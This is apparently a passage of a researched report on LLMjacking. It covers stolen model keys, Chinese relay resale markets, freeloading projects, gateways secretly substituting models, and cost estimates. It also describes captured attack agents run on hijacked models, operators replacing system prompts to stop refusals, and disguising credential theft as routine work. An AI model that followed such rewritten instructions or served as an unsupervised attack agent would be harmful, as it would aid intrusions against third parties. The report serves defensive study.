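| Paid subscriptions split among many people | Partly the relay, partly the provider | The provider's |
| Contracts signed through companies abroad | The relay | The provider's regional restrictions |

Using stolen keys or open servers is plainly resource hijacking. Collecting free allowances in bulk also takes resources without permission, but the provider bears the loss rather than a customer. Split subscriptions are harder to classify. The provider sets a flat monthly price assuming that one person will use the account, and the relay profits by getting as much use out of it as possible. A company that gets around a regional block and pays its full bill doesn't take anyone's computing power, though what it does may be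 wrong for other reasons.

A single relay can mix these sources, and a buyer usually can't tell which one supplied a given answer. Counting relays therefore doesn't measure the number of thefts. A buyer who sees the purchase as a harmless way around a regional block may be using access that another company is paying for.

### 513 projects that repackage free access

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the part of the trade that depends on free access. The researchers, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, studied open-source projects that turn the free use a provider offers through its own website or app into an API for other programs. One project they mention lets programmers write code with the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. The study excludes projects that rely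 only on paid subscriptions, ordinary developer access or models running on the user's own machine.

The researchers searched GitHub, Google, Reddit and the forum LINUX DO by hand and collected 100 candidate projects. Two researchers worked out the criteria together on 30 projects and judged the other 70 independently, with very close agreement. Of the 100, 76 qualified. The team then ran 24 searches on GitHub, which returned 5,181 different projects. Using automated code analysis and an AI coding agent, they looked for projects that passed outside requests to a provider's free product and returned the answers. They found 510 and confirmed 507 of them by hand. Adding the 76 earlier projects and removing duplicates brought the total to 513.

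They also checked a random sample of 100 projects that their method had rejected and found two that should have been included. At that rate, the method would have wrongly rejected about 90 of the roughly 4,500 projects it excluded. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but 513 is probably an undercount even of the relevant projects the searches returned. The count also leaves out private code and anything hosted outside GitHub.

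The 513 projects drew on 64 AI services. Just over half supported at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT chat websites. DeepSeek was the most common, with 105 projects. DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese services, so regional blocks can't explain much of the demand for them in China. Their popularity suggests that many people want model access without paying.

Of the 513 projects, 477 (93.0%) appeared on GitHub in 2026, including 91 in September. Use may have grown more slowly than the number of projects. GitHub may also have removed older projects before the researchers searched, which would make the remaining ones look newer. More than half of the projects contained code history from before their creation date, a sign that people had copied or moved existing work. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 110 had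 no further changes in that time.

GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, were distributed even more unevenly. The median project had one star, and the top ten held 89.0% of the total. A few well-maintained projects probably account for most of the use, so providers might achieve more by focusing on those than by pursuing all 513.

To find out whether the projects broke any rules, the researchers read the terms of service they could obtain, which covered 62 services. They looked for rules against five practices: automated access, sharing an account, passing the service on to others, using several accounts to collect free allowances, and evading usage limits. The terms of 58 services explicitly prohibited at least one. Counting partial restrictions, 57 services restricted automated access and 50 restricted passing the service on, but only 35 restricted using several accounts or repeatedly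 claiming free allowances.

A service meets the "at least one of five" threshold by forbidding a single practice, such as account sharing, so a particular project may rely on something the terms don't mention. But 57 of 62 services restricted automated access, which nearly all of these projects need, so most of the projects probably break at least one rule of the service they use.

Some of this activity supplies resellers. On 19.1% of the 1,588 routes that Hou and colleagues traced through the code, the software could choose or switch between accounts, so an operator with many accounts could use the free allowance on each. They also cite a case at Kilo Code, a coding-assistant company, where attackers created thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then sold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them. Another seller, Poison Claude, advertised discounted access that relied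 on promotional credits from AWS. The payments company Stripe suspected that 7.4% of the customer sign-ups it analyzed at AI companies came from people using multiple accounts.

### The relay trade of 2026

The best-documented part of the market serves Chinese developers, who call relays "transfer stations." *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that analyzes internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related open-source programs. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so providers couldn't remove most of the supply by persuading one host to act.

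These are counts of servers, and one business may run many of them, while someone else may set one up for a few friends. The count is also too recent to show how fast the trade is growing, because the researchers found more relays as they kept searching.

Other evidence suggests that an industry has grown around the software. The page for the newer program listed 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sold model access through relays, two sold AI accounts, and seven sold connections through home internet addresses, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary households. Team Cymru believes the account sellers exploit promotional offers and possibly use stolen credentials, so relays that don't steal access themselves may still buy it from people who do. An investigation quoted on the link blog skybrian-links also describes price-comparison sites and affiliate programs.

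Price is one reason people buy. Tom's Hardware reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found relays selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Qian attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, secret substitution of other models, and the resale of customers' prompts and answers as training data. The 90% discount is an extreme and shouldn't be taken as typical of the market. Pillar recorded discounts of 40% to 60%.

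Regional restrictions also create demand for unofficial access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local developers still want American models for their stronger coding abilities. In a June 2026 notice, China's Ministry of State Security acknowledged that relay services offered convenience, lower prices and otherwise unavailable models. It warned that some stored users' data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it. It also said the market included legitimate operators, since some relays offer access to Chinese models too.

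IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian District where six of 30 companies were reselling AI access. IANS took the account from a South Korean newspaper, which cited The Information, an American technology publication. Haidian is full of universities and technology companies, so the building can't be treated as representative of the country. The account also puts the number of such businesses nationwide in the tens of thousands, but doesn't explain how they were counted.

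*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that larger companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had also got around the restrictions by using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. According to IANS, resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS.

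According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such checks should reduce the supply of fake accounts. They may also raise the value of verified accounts, including those of legitimate customers, and so give thieves more reason to steal them.

Relays also make it harder for providers to see who is using a model. A provider can normally notice a suspicious series of requests from one customer and close the account. Behind a relay, many customers share an account, and one customer's requests may move between accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the nonprofit's catalog of attacks on AI systems, warns that this mixing makes malicious activity difficult to detect and lists offensive hacking and targeted phishing among the possible uses. If a provider does close an account, the relay loses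 that account, but the person responsible can continue through another.

### Relays as a source of training data

Some buyers want access for distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training their own cheaper model on its answers. Major providers prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models, which gives these buyers a reason to hide their identity by using someone else's accounts.

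Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so the activity is hard to spot from any one account. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but it is also the only party that can see all of the accounts behind these figures.

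Commsrisk quotes Qian as arguing that Anthropic has not grasped the scale of the problem, because a much larger public market exists beyond the handful of labs it named. Relay operators in that market can collect training data without querying the model themselves, because every prompt and answer passes through their servers, where they can keep a copy. According to devtake, several Chinese developers told investigators that these logs were the real business and that low prices served to attract users.

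Relay logs are plausibly useful to AI labs, because programmers working on real problems ask more varied questions than a lab could readily invent, and records of an agent's tool calls show how it worked through a long task. But the developers' statements don't establish how many relays sell logs or how much buyers pay for them. A relay that runs on stolen keys can make money at very low prices without selling any data.

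Traffic measurements haven't established how much distillation takes place. Team Cymru examined one group of relays in the United States and found more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to 304 of them. Over eight days in August, the users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't see the prompts or answers, so they couldn't confirm distillation.

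The lopsided ratio of input to output may come from ordinary use of coding agents, which send long files and earlier steps back to the model with each request and often receive a short answer. Someone collecting answers for training would normally want long ones. The ratio therefore fits heavy use of agents at least as well as distillation, although a lab trying to copy an agent's behavior could produce the same pattern.

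### Do relays deliver the model they sell?

A relay can save money by sending a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. The customer gets a plausible answer labeled as coming from the chosen model and may never find out. Researchers have tried to detect this substitution from the outside, with poor results for buyers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study from the German research center CISPA, identified 17 "shadow APIs," unofficial services that claim to provide access to official models, and found that researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The study tested three in detail, in part by comparing their answers with the "fingerprints" of the models they advertised. About 46% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model. SOCRadar notes that 11 of the 17 services ran on one of two related open-source gateway programs, both of which also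 have legitimate uses.

The failure rate can't serve as an estimate for all relays because it comes from three services that the researchers picked as representative rather than at random. A failed fingerprint test is also a statistical judgment. If a relay adds its own instructions to each request, a genuine model's answers could change enough to fail the test.

Some gaps are too large for that explanation to be very convincing. devtake reports that a service marketed as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored 83.82%. The most likely cause is a weaker model, though a relay that cut off prompts or answers could also lower the score.

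Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways for several kinds of failure. To check which model was answering, they asked for step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, science, recent events and geography. They then trained a classifier to recognize each model by features such as the correctness, number of steps and formatting of its answers. They avoided asking the model for its name, because a gateway can use hidden instructions to control the reply.

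A second test was a 25-turn conversation. The researchers gave the model an identity and told it a user's preference, changed the preference partway through, and asked for both at the end. Models don't retain earlier turns between requests, so each new request has to include the whole conversation. If a gateway silently removes old material to save tokens, a good model can appear to have poor recall.

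They also checked the bills. For each request they worked out the expected cost as

(input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

and compared it with what the gateway charged. Cached tokens are repeated input that the provider has already processed and usually bills at a lower rate. A gateway can overcharge by reporting too many tokens, by keeping the cache discount for itself or by departing from its published prices.

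The researchers found that the ten gateways often didn't deliver what they promised, with problems including substituted models, lost conversation history and charges that didn't match the announced prices. Response times also varied widely, but this is weaker evidence of deception because a busy network or a long queue can also cause it.

A commercial gateway may be authorized to resell the models it offers, so these findings don't show how relays with stolen access behave. Such relays probably have even less reason to be honest, since a customer who knowingly bought stolen access can't easily complain. Substitution would also harm customers who collect answers as training data, because they might pay for Claude's outputs and end up training on those of a much weaker model.

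## What the theft costs and how well its size is known

A relay's prices show what stolen model access is worth to buyers, which can be far less than it costs the key's owner. Jet Night charged about $60 a month, while one company received a bill of nearly $1 million. Published figures for owners' losses come from bills that victims received, worst cases that researchers calculated from price lists and usage limits, and attempts that honeypots recorded. Only the bills show actual charges.

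### The bills in Google's report

The largest published bills appear in the November 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organizations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thief's access. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia Pacific region. Muncaster writes that Mandiant responded to "multiple incidents" in 2026, which is too vague to calculate an average or show how often a bill reaches six figures.

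In one case, Sugue reports, intruders made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. Duggan connects those calls to the bill of nearly $1 million. Treating all three totals as round figures gives:

- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call
- 500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds = about 17 calls a second
- $1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 an hour

Two dollars is a lot for one call. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, it would buy 500,000 input tokens or 100,000 output tokens, whereas a short customer-service exchange costs about two cents. The intruders may have been running agents that sent very long requests, or generating something more expensive than text, such as video.

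The bill may also cover more than those eight hours, since Sugue reports the calls and the bill as separate findings. If one victim lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, "more than $100,000 in a single day" would greatly understate the worst day Google saw. At $100,000 a day, a thief would need ten days to reach $1 million. The daily figure is therefore more reliable than the hourly one, which is correct only if the calls and the bill come from the same eight hours.

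### METR's $600,000

A slower theft can also be expensive if nobody notices it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, published a detailed account of one it suffered in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, and a fault in the application silently switched off the login check. An attacker obtained a model key from the machine and used it for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. The daily rate was less than a third of that in Google's worst cases, but the total was more than half of Google's largest.

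METR regularly runs large evaluations, so its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. Not everyone could see the requests that hit rate limits on its internal dashboard. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so no growing bill drew attention to the theft. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, calls the sum a bill in the headline but explains that METR didn't have to pay it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes it more precisely as the commercial value of the credits. The developer bore the cost of running the requests, which is unknown but presumably less than the list price.

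### Smaller victims and disputed refunds

Other victims have reported smaller bills that they were less able to afford. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a three-developer team in Mexico whose AI services normally cost about $180 a month. In February 2026 someone used the team's Google Cloud key to generate text and images with Gemini, Google's family of models. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) puts the charges at $82,314.44 over roughly two days, about 455 times the usual monthly cost. In early March the developers said Google had not yet offered to reduce the bill.

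The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes a customer named Danan, who saw another $5,000 in charges appear in five minutes while he was looking for their source. By the time he shut the service down, his card had been charged $10,138, almost entirely for video and images from models he had never used. He said he had set spending caps. In those five minutes he was losing money at a rate of about $60,000 an hour, which makes the $125,000 an hour in Google's case easier to believe if the intruders there were also generating video.

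Victims report similar bills on Google's developer forum. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, the owner of a small personal app describes losing about $2,200. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a $14,000 bill at a family tire shop in Brazil. *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported*, a post about an incident in April 2026, lists other cases, including one of €54,000 in Europe and one of more than $67,000 in South Korea. Mandiant's clients are not a cross-section of victims. For example, the regions in Google's report do not include Europe.

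Some of these people say their keys were never secret. A website that displays a Google map normally carries a key in its public code, and Danan said he was following Google's advice when he exposed his. The relative who wrote about the tire shop says a key made for maps silently gained access to Gemini. If that is right, a thief didn't need to break into anything, and a count of stolen secrets would leave this case out.

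It is hard to tell how much of this money the victims ended up losing. Google told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes an organization still waiting for a decision after two months. But the app owner with the $2,200 bill wrote that Google staff had been helpful in resolving similar cases. Forum posts probably overrepresent unresolved disputes, since someone who gets a quick refund has little reason to write. The posters are also asking for money back and want to appear blameless, although Google could easily check the amounts they report.

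### How Sysdig reached $46,000 and $100,000 a day

Sysdig published two daily cost figures in 2024 that came from calculations, not bills. Brucato produced the first, using the prices for Claude 2 on Amazon's cloud: $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. The average of the two is $0.016. Amazon's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute. Brucato assumed that a thief would use the full quota around the clock in four of Amazon's regions, the separate geographic areas in which it runs data centers:

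(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Brucato presented this as a worst case. The intruders who prompted the estimate had only tested the account.

The formula multiplies its terms, so milder assumptions reduce the total quickly. For example, a simple average of the input and output prices assumes equal amounts of input and output, but coding agent users tend to send much more text than they receive.

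| Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Brucato's worst case | $46,080 |
| Nine-tenths of the tokens are input | $27,648 |
| The thief uses one region | $11,520 |
| The thief uses a tenth of the quota | $4,608 |
| All three changes together | $691 |

The second estimate appeared four months later in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Sysdig reasoned that a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, could cost two to three times as much, which would bring the daily total to between $92,000 and $138,000. This holds only if Amazon let customers use Opus at the same rate as the earlier model. The estimate rose because Sysdig based it on a more expensive model, so it would have risen even if thieves had changed nothing.

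ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* later reported that victims' daily costs had roughly doubled in six months, from $46,000 to more than $100,000. Readers would reasonably assume that real victims had been billed both amounts.

Mandiant has since seen actual charges above $100,000 in a day, so Sysdig was right about how much damage an intruder could do. But the formula doesn't measure how often this happens, so multiplying $100,000 by a number of stolen keys would give a meaningless total.

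### Why honeypot counts don't convert into losses

The largest numbers in the coverage of LLMjacking are often counts of attempts. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions on its honeypot, which Techzine reported under the headline *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Much of that traffic came from the separate campaign looking for MCP servers.

A session on a honeypot doesn't leave a real customer with a bill. To estimate losses from these sessions, a researcher would need to know how many real systems the same people tried, how often they got in, how much they used afterwards and at what price, none of which a honeypot can show. The number of sessions is also a poor guide to losses, because a persistent scanner may generate thousands without finding anything worth using, while a thief who finds a good server might need only one.

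Server honeypots also miss the route that led to many of the most expensive cases. The Hacker News reports that exposed or stolen cloud identity credentials were the most common way in for the intruders Google studied. Someone with a working credential can send requests straight to the provider without touching a decoy server. Honeypots can show which models attackers look for and how they test them, but honeypot traffic could rise while losses fell, or fall while losses rose.

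Counts of exposed servers, such as the 175,000 running Ollama, don't convert into losses either, since they measure opportunities for theft.

### Growth claims and their starting points

Sysdig's 2024 article also reported a tenfold increase in model requests during July. The company had been monitoring attackers' use of Amazon's model service for several months and had usually seen a few hundred requests a day. It counted more than 85,000 in total, of which 61,000 arrived within three hours on July 11 and another 15,000 on July 24. These two bursts made up about 89% of the total, and a single heavy user could have caused either one. The tenfold rise is therefore poor evidence that ten times as many people were stealing access or that ten times as many companies were losing money.

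Sysdig also reported twice as many unique IP addresses. Its address analysis covered attacks on a single set of credentials, so the increase might mean that more people had obtained those credentials or that the same people were switching addresses.

A more recent claim, attributed to Sysdig, is that credential theft aimed at AI services rose 376% between late 2025 and early 2026. The Sysdig article cited for it, Morin's account of the LLMjacking market, does not include that figure. Morin published the article on February 24, 2026, so it could not have covered the whole first quarter.

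The 376% rise is hard to interpret without the original counts, because it could be an increase from 21 incidents to 100 or from 21,000 to 100,000. It also matters whether Sysdig counted stolen keys, attempted thefts or security alerts. If it counted alerts among its own customers, the number would grow whenever it gained customers, improved its detection or saw existing customers adopt more AI services. Until someone publishes the count and the method, the 376% shouldn't be used as a measure of growth.

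Theft has probably increased all the same. In 2024 Sysdig described activity on a small number of accounts. By 2026 Mandiant was investigating cases on several continents, and shops were selling monthly subscriptions. But legitimate use of AI also grew enormously over those two years, so theft could have risen sharply even if a typical customer's risk stayed the same or fell.

### The missing numbers

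A credible estimate of total losses would need a count of victims. Google has described individual cases but has not said how many companies its investigators helped, and even that number would leave out victims who went elsewhere or never noticed the theft. Providers are better placed to count victims because they receive the complaints and can compare usage across accounts. They would also need to publish how many customers dispute charges, how much they refund and how long refunds take. Without refund data, adding up bills would overstate customers' losses by an unknown amount.

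A random sample would help estimate the thefts that no one reports. A provider could select accounts at random and check recent usage with their owners, or a statistical agency could survey businesses. Both would miss some theft because owners may not recognize it, but they would include companies with small losses or none.

Most of the prominent figures come from companies that sell security products, and Google also sells the cloud services on which some of the theft takes place. Their observations can still be accurate, but they choose which cases to publicize, and a million-dollar bill attracts more attention than a $200 one. Victims may keep quiet because admitting to a stolen key is embarrassing. These biases may not cancel out, so the true total could be well above or below what the published cases suggest.

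CISA's catalog and the academic study by Hou and colleagues cover related activity but don't measure losses, so they provide only a partial check. METR's account is useful because METR doesn't sell protection and had to admit its own mistakes to publish it. It independently confirms that one stolen key can yield hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of model use, but a single case can't show how common such thefts are.

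## What hijacked models are used for

An invoice shows how much a thief used a model but seldom what they used it for. Researchers can learn the purpose only from the text of the prompts. When Sysdig analyzed a collection of captured prompts in September 2024, nearly all of the content was role-play. By 2026, several companies were also capturing instructions from automated attack tools.

### The prompts captured in 2024

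After coining the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, Sysdig continued to monitor how stolen credentials were used on Amazon's model service, with detailed logging turned on. About 95% of the content it captured was role-play, in which a user talks to the model as though it were a character in a game. Most of these conversations were sexual.

Role-players often use a program called SillyTavern, which provides the chat window but not the model, so users have to find their own access to one. A long conversation with a leading model gets expensive, and many models restrict adult content. Sysdig found that a market in credentials had developed around the hobby. Some credentials were paid for, some came from free trials, and some were stolen.

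The other uses varied. Someone wanted help cheating at a puzzle to get a perfect score. Others had Claude read the text in images, most of which were adult. One user asked a model to write a program that would hold several creative-writing conversations at once, save the results, and start over whenever the model refused.

Sysdig gives the languages as 80% English and 10% Korean, with the rest split among Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese, but it is not entirely clear what these are percentages of. Because so much of the material was role-play, Sysdig says it "filtered the results to work with around 4,800 prompts." It had counted more than 85,000 requests, and 5% of 85,000 is 4,250, so the 4,800 prompts may be roughly what remained after the role-play was removed. If so, the language figures leave out most of the traffic.

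Some users were getting around sanctions. Amazon and Microsoft, among others, restricted their services in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. One captured prompt contained a student's degree project, which was a chatbot for looking up timetables and grades, and Sysdig used the names in it to identify a Russian university. Sysdig thinks the student reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia, so the student may never have handled a stolen key. Sysdig saw many more prompts in Russian, which could have come from Russian speakers anywhere, but singled this one out as having enough detail to prove where it came from.

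More importantly, the sample covers only hijackers who didn't check whether the owner was recording their prompts. Sysdig had already seen other hijackers avoid accounts with detailed logging, and by September some were switching the logging off. People planning a crime had more reason to avoid logging than people writing erotica. The 95% is also a share of content, not of users, and a role-player produces a new prompt with every line of dialogue. Two bursts accounted for most of the requests, so a few heavy users could have shaped the result.

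In that article, Sysdig also chose not to cover the use of hijacked models as weapons. The lack of attacks in its account therefore isn't evidence that none happened, and the 95% can't be a baseline for measuring how much criminal use has grown since.

### Ordinary uses in 2026

People still use hijacked models for harmless purposes. Kaspersky describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, look like a powerful private AI server. A script answered requests with the most suitable of 500 stored responses, with no model involved. In a month the device received more than 113,000 requests, about 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI systems. In the final week it received 175 active attempts to hijack the supposed model, an average of 25 a day.

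One visitor wanted technical documentation for a microprocessor organized, and another wanted an erotic novel. Someone tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server. Another visitor submitted social media posts about newly discovered software flaws and asked for the information in structured form, which would be useful to a security analyst as well as an attacker.

The decoy probably influenced who visited and how long they stayed. It was presented as running a model with its safety training removed, which would appeal to people whose requests other models refuse. Its stored answers would have frustrated anyone with a long or complicated job, so the experiment was unlikely to record an agent at work. By the third week, one widely used scanning tool had begun sending simple abstract questions to distinguish live models from stored answers.

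### Three operators on Zenity's decoys

Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, reported in June 2026 that three operators had tried to run agents on its decoy servers. It recorded their activity on March 19 and 20.

One operator sent an Ollama decoy the full instructions for Strix, an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's consent. The instructions told the agent to work through at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. The operator directed it at the website of an established French auction house, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before it made any progress. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was supervising the autonomous tool fairly closely.

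Zenity doesn't name the auction site or say whether it had agreed to any testing. The instructions included a claim of full authorization, but a user can write that whether or not it is true. A professional with a contract would be unlikely to send a client's details through a stranger's server, though a freelancer hunting for rewards might be less careful.

Another operator checked which models an Ollama decoy offered, then connected it to HexStrike AI, a free program that lets a model control more than 150 security tools. The operator did not go on to specify a target, and Zenity thinks they were setting up and testing the arrangement.

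The remaining operator used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a LiteLLM gateway that Zenity had set to accept a placeholder key. The operator had replaced the agent's normal instructions with ones meant to stop the model from refusing. Zenity believes the new instructions were for reverse engineering websites, or working out how a site's code operates from the outside. In 18 requests, the operator's messages contained only greetings and other test text. This case is the least clearly criminal of the three, since people also reverse engineer websites to collect data from them or to make their own software work with them.

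Zenity later described its findings more strongly. *Proof Over Prediction*, published in August, says that attackers were running autonomous agents against live third-party targets through hijacked AI systems. The June report describes one such target, and the attack on it failed. The August article also says that Zenity's sensors recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Three operators among that many attempts don't give a rate, because one operator may make hundreds of attempts, but most visitors were evidently not running attack agents.

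### A tool under development

The attack tool that Sysdig found on an open Ollama server in June 2026 was more developed. It sent its instructions to the model with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct nearly the whole design (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*).

The tool divides a break-in into small stages. It prompts the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws and write a test attack for one of them. Other stages search copied files for passwords or choose the next step toward fuller control of the machine. A controlling stage can direct the whole sequence until the tool can run commands on the target.

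At each stage the model has to answer in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read, and that program contacts the target. In one version the model can only suggest attacks, and separate code checks whether any of them succeeded, so the tool doesn't rely on the model's own claim of success. The instructions also tell the model to treat text from a target as data, in case the target's pages contain commands meant to mislead it. Clark takes this care as a sign that someone intends to maintain the software.

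During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, Sysdig saw the developer add new stages to the tool and rewrite existing ones, two of them three times. A session two days later, which lasted six and a half hours, included the additions from the start. All four sessions came from home or small-business internet connections in India, and Clark attributes them to the same person or group.

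Every target was on a private network. Some were made-up applications that the developer had apparently built for practice, and others were in an address range used by HackTheBox, a service where people practice hacking legally. Clark concedes that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server to build it would still be illegal.

So "attack" slightly overstates what Sysdig captured. The capture is good evidence that someone used hijacked computing power to develop an attack tool that looks capable, but it doesn't show that the tool works against a company's defenses. Clark also mentions a May 2026 intrusion in which an agent reached a company's internal database. The model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't see, so nobody outside knows who was paying for it.

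### An agent that mines cryptocurrency

The agent that Symantec captured in the summer of 2026 had a more obviously criminal aim. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, writes that its operators sent their complete working instructions to a decoy they believed was a real model. The agent was supposed to scan the internet for targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

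The 100,000 figure is a limit the operators set, not a record of what the agent did. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy didn't run any of the agent's roughly 74 tools. Symantec's researchers also said that none of the individual techniques was new. They see the danger in the combination, because an operator with little skill can give the model a goal and leave it to work.

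In this scheme, LLMjacking leads to cryptojacking, as the operators use one victim's model to take over other victims' processors. A day after the agent's instructions arrived, a request from another address contained a concealed script for installing mining software, apparently written for servers that manage security cameras.

Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests. Markovic reports that most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files, so the mining agent again accounted for a small part of the traffic.

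Some attackers want an agent to assist them rather than work alone. In October 2026 the French security company Sekoia described an intruder on a decoy running Flowise, a platform that connects models to company data and tools. The intruder stole the credentials stored there, then tried to use the platform's AI agent to analyze reconnaissance material from real targets.

Four companies captured similar behavior on separate decoys and monitored servers within about seven months, so it is unlikely that they were all observing the same lone actor. None recorded a completed break-in at a real target, and they could hardly have done so, because responsible researchers block such attacks or decline to run them. The captures show that people are building and testing attack agents on hijacked models, but not how often the attempts succeed on servers that nobody is studying.

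### What stolen access offers besides free use

Running an agent on a hijacked model can save an attacker a lot of money. Zenity's Strix operator sent a prompt of 140,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens at 3.5 characters each. Claude Opus 5.5 charges $4 per million input tokens, so reading that prompt once would cost 16 cents. An agent that sent a prompt of that length at each of 2,000 steps would cost $320, before any discount for repeated text and excluding the model's answers. At 100,000 steps, it would cost $16,000. A mining operation would need to earn that back in coins, so it makes much more sense if someone else pays for the model. The attacker saves less if a small open-weight model is enough, because those are cheap to rent.

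Hijackers may value concealment as much as saving money. Fishbein points out that commercial providers look for abuse and close the accounts behind it, and that investigators can trace a payment method. With a stolen key, the account and payment details belong to the victim. The provider may still notice the attack, but the evidence first leads to the victim, and closing the account hurts the victim more than the thief. An open server involves no commercial provider, and the hijacker may find a model already installed with its safety training removed, as Fishbein did on at least one server.

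Using a hijacked model hides the attacker from the model's provider, but not necessarily from the targets. In the tool that Sysdig captured, the model returned text and the developer's own software contacted the targets. A company under attack would see the address that software connected from, unless the attacker disguised it some other way. Zenity compares hijacked models to a botnet, a network of infected machines that criminals control remotely. The owners are unsuspecting in both cases, but the machines in a botnet typically send the attack traffic themselves.

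Attackers can also get model access without taking it from another customer. Many providers offer free accounts for no more than an email address, and some middlemen accept cryptocurrency and pay for a real account on the buyer's behalf. Fishbein scored the options from 0 to 5, with higher scores better for the attacker:

| Source of access | Model rarely refuses | Model's ability | Works with tools | Amount of use | Cost |
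|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked keys | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Open model servers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Free accounts and services | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Commercial models through a cryptocurrency middleman | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgments. Her low score for how much use stolen keys provide is hard to accept, because she based it on keys she found on VirusTotal, most of which no longer worked. A key taken directly from a working machine can last far longer, as METR's did when it was used for weeks.

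She lists five malicious programs that query a model while they run, and they suggest that hijacking is only one of several ways criminals get access to models. QUIETVAULT uses whatever AI tools are already installed on the victim's computer to search for secrets. Two others contain keys whose origin she couldn't determine, another calls a service that offers free accounts, and the fifth is a university prototype that runs a model on the infected machine.

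### The drawbacks

The models on open servers are usually much weaker than the commercial ones. Three of the four open-weight models that Sysdig's attacker requested had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tool seems designed to work around this weakness by asking narrow questions with a fixed answer format, which a small model handles better than an entire break-in. This approach may not be enough against a well-defended company.

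The same tool requested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server can't host. Clark concludes that the tool worked with any provider and the developer had simply pointed it at a free server. A stolen commercial key would give an attacker a capable enough model, but would bring back the provider's monitoring and the model's refusals. The operators of the mining agent Symantec described evidently expected refusals, because their instructions presented credential theft as routine development work.

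An attacker can also lose access in the middle of a job, since the owner may revoke the key, close the server or turn the computer off for the night. The agent can continue if its operator has another server ready, because the record of the work so far can stay on the attacker's machine and most AI software accepts requests in the same format. Switching to a weaker model could still spoil a long task.

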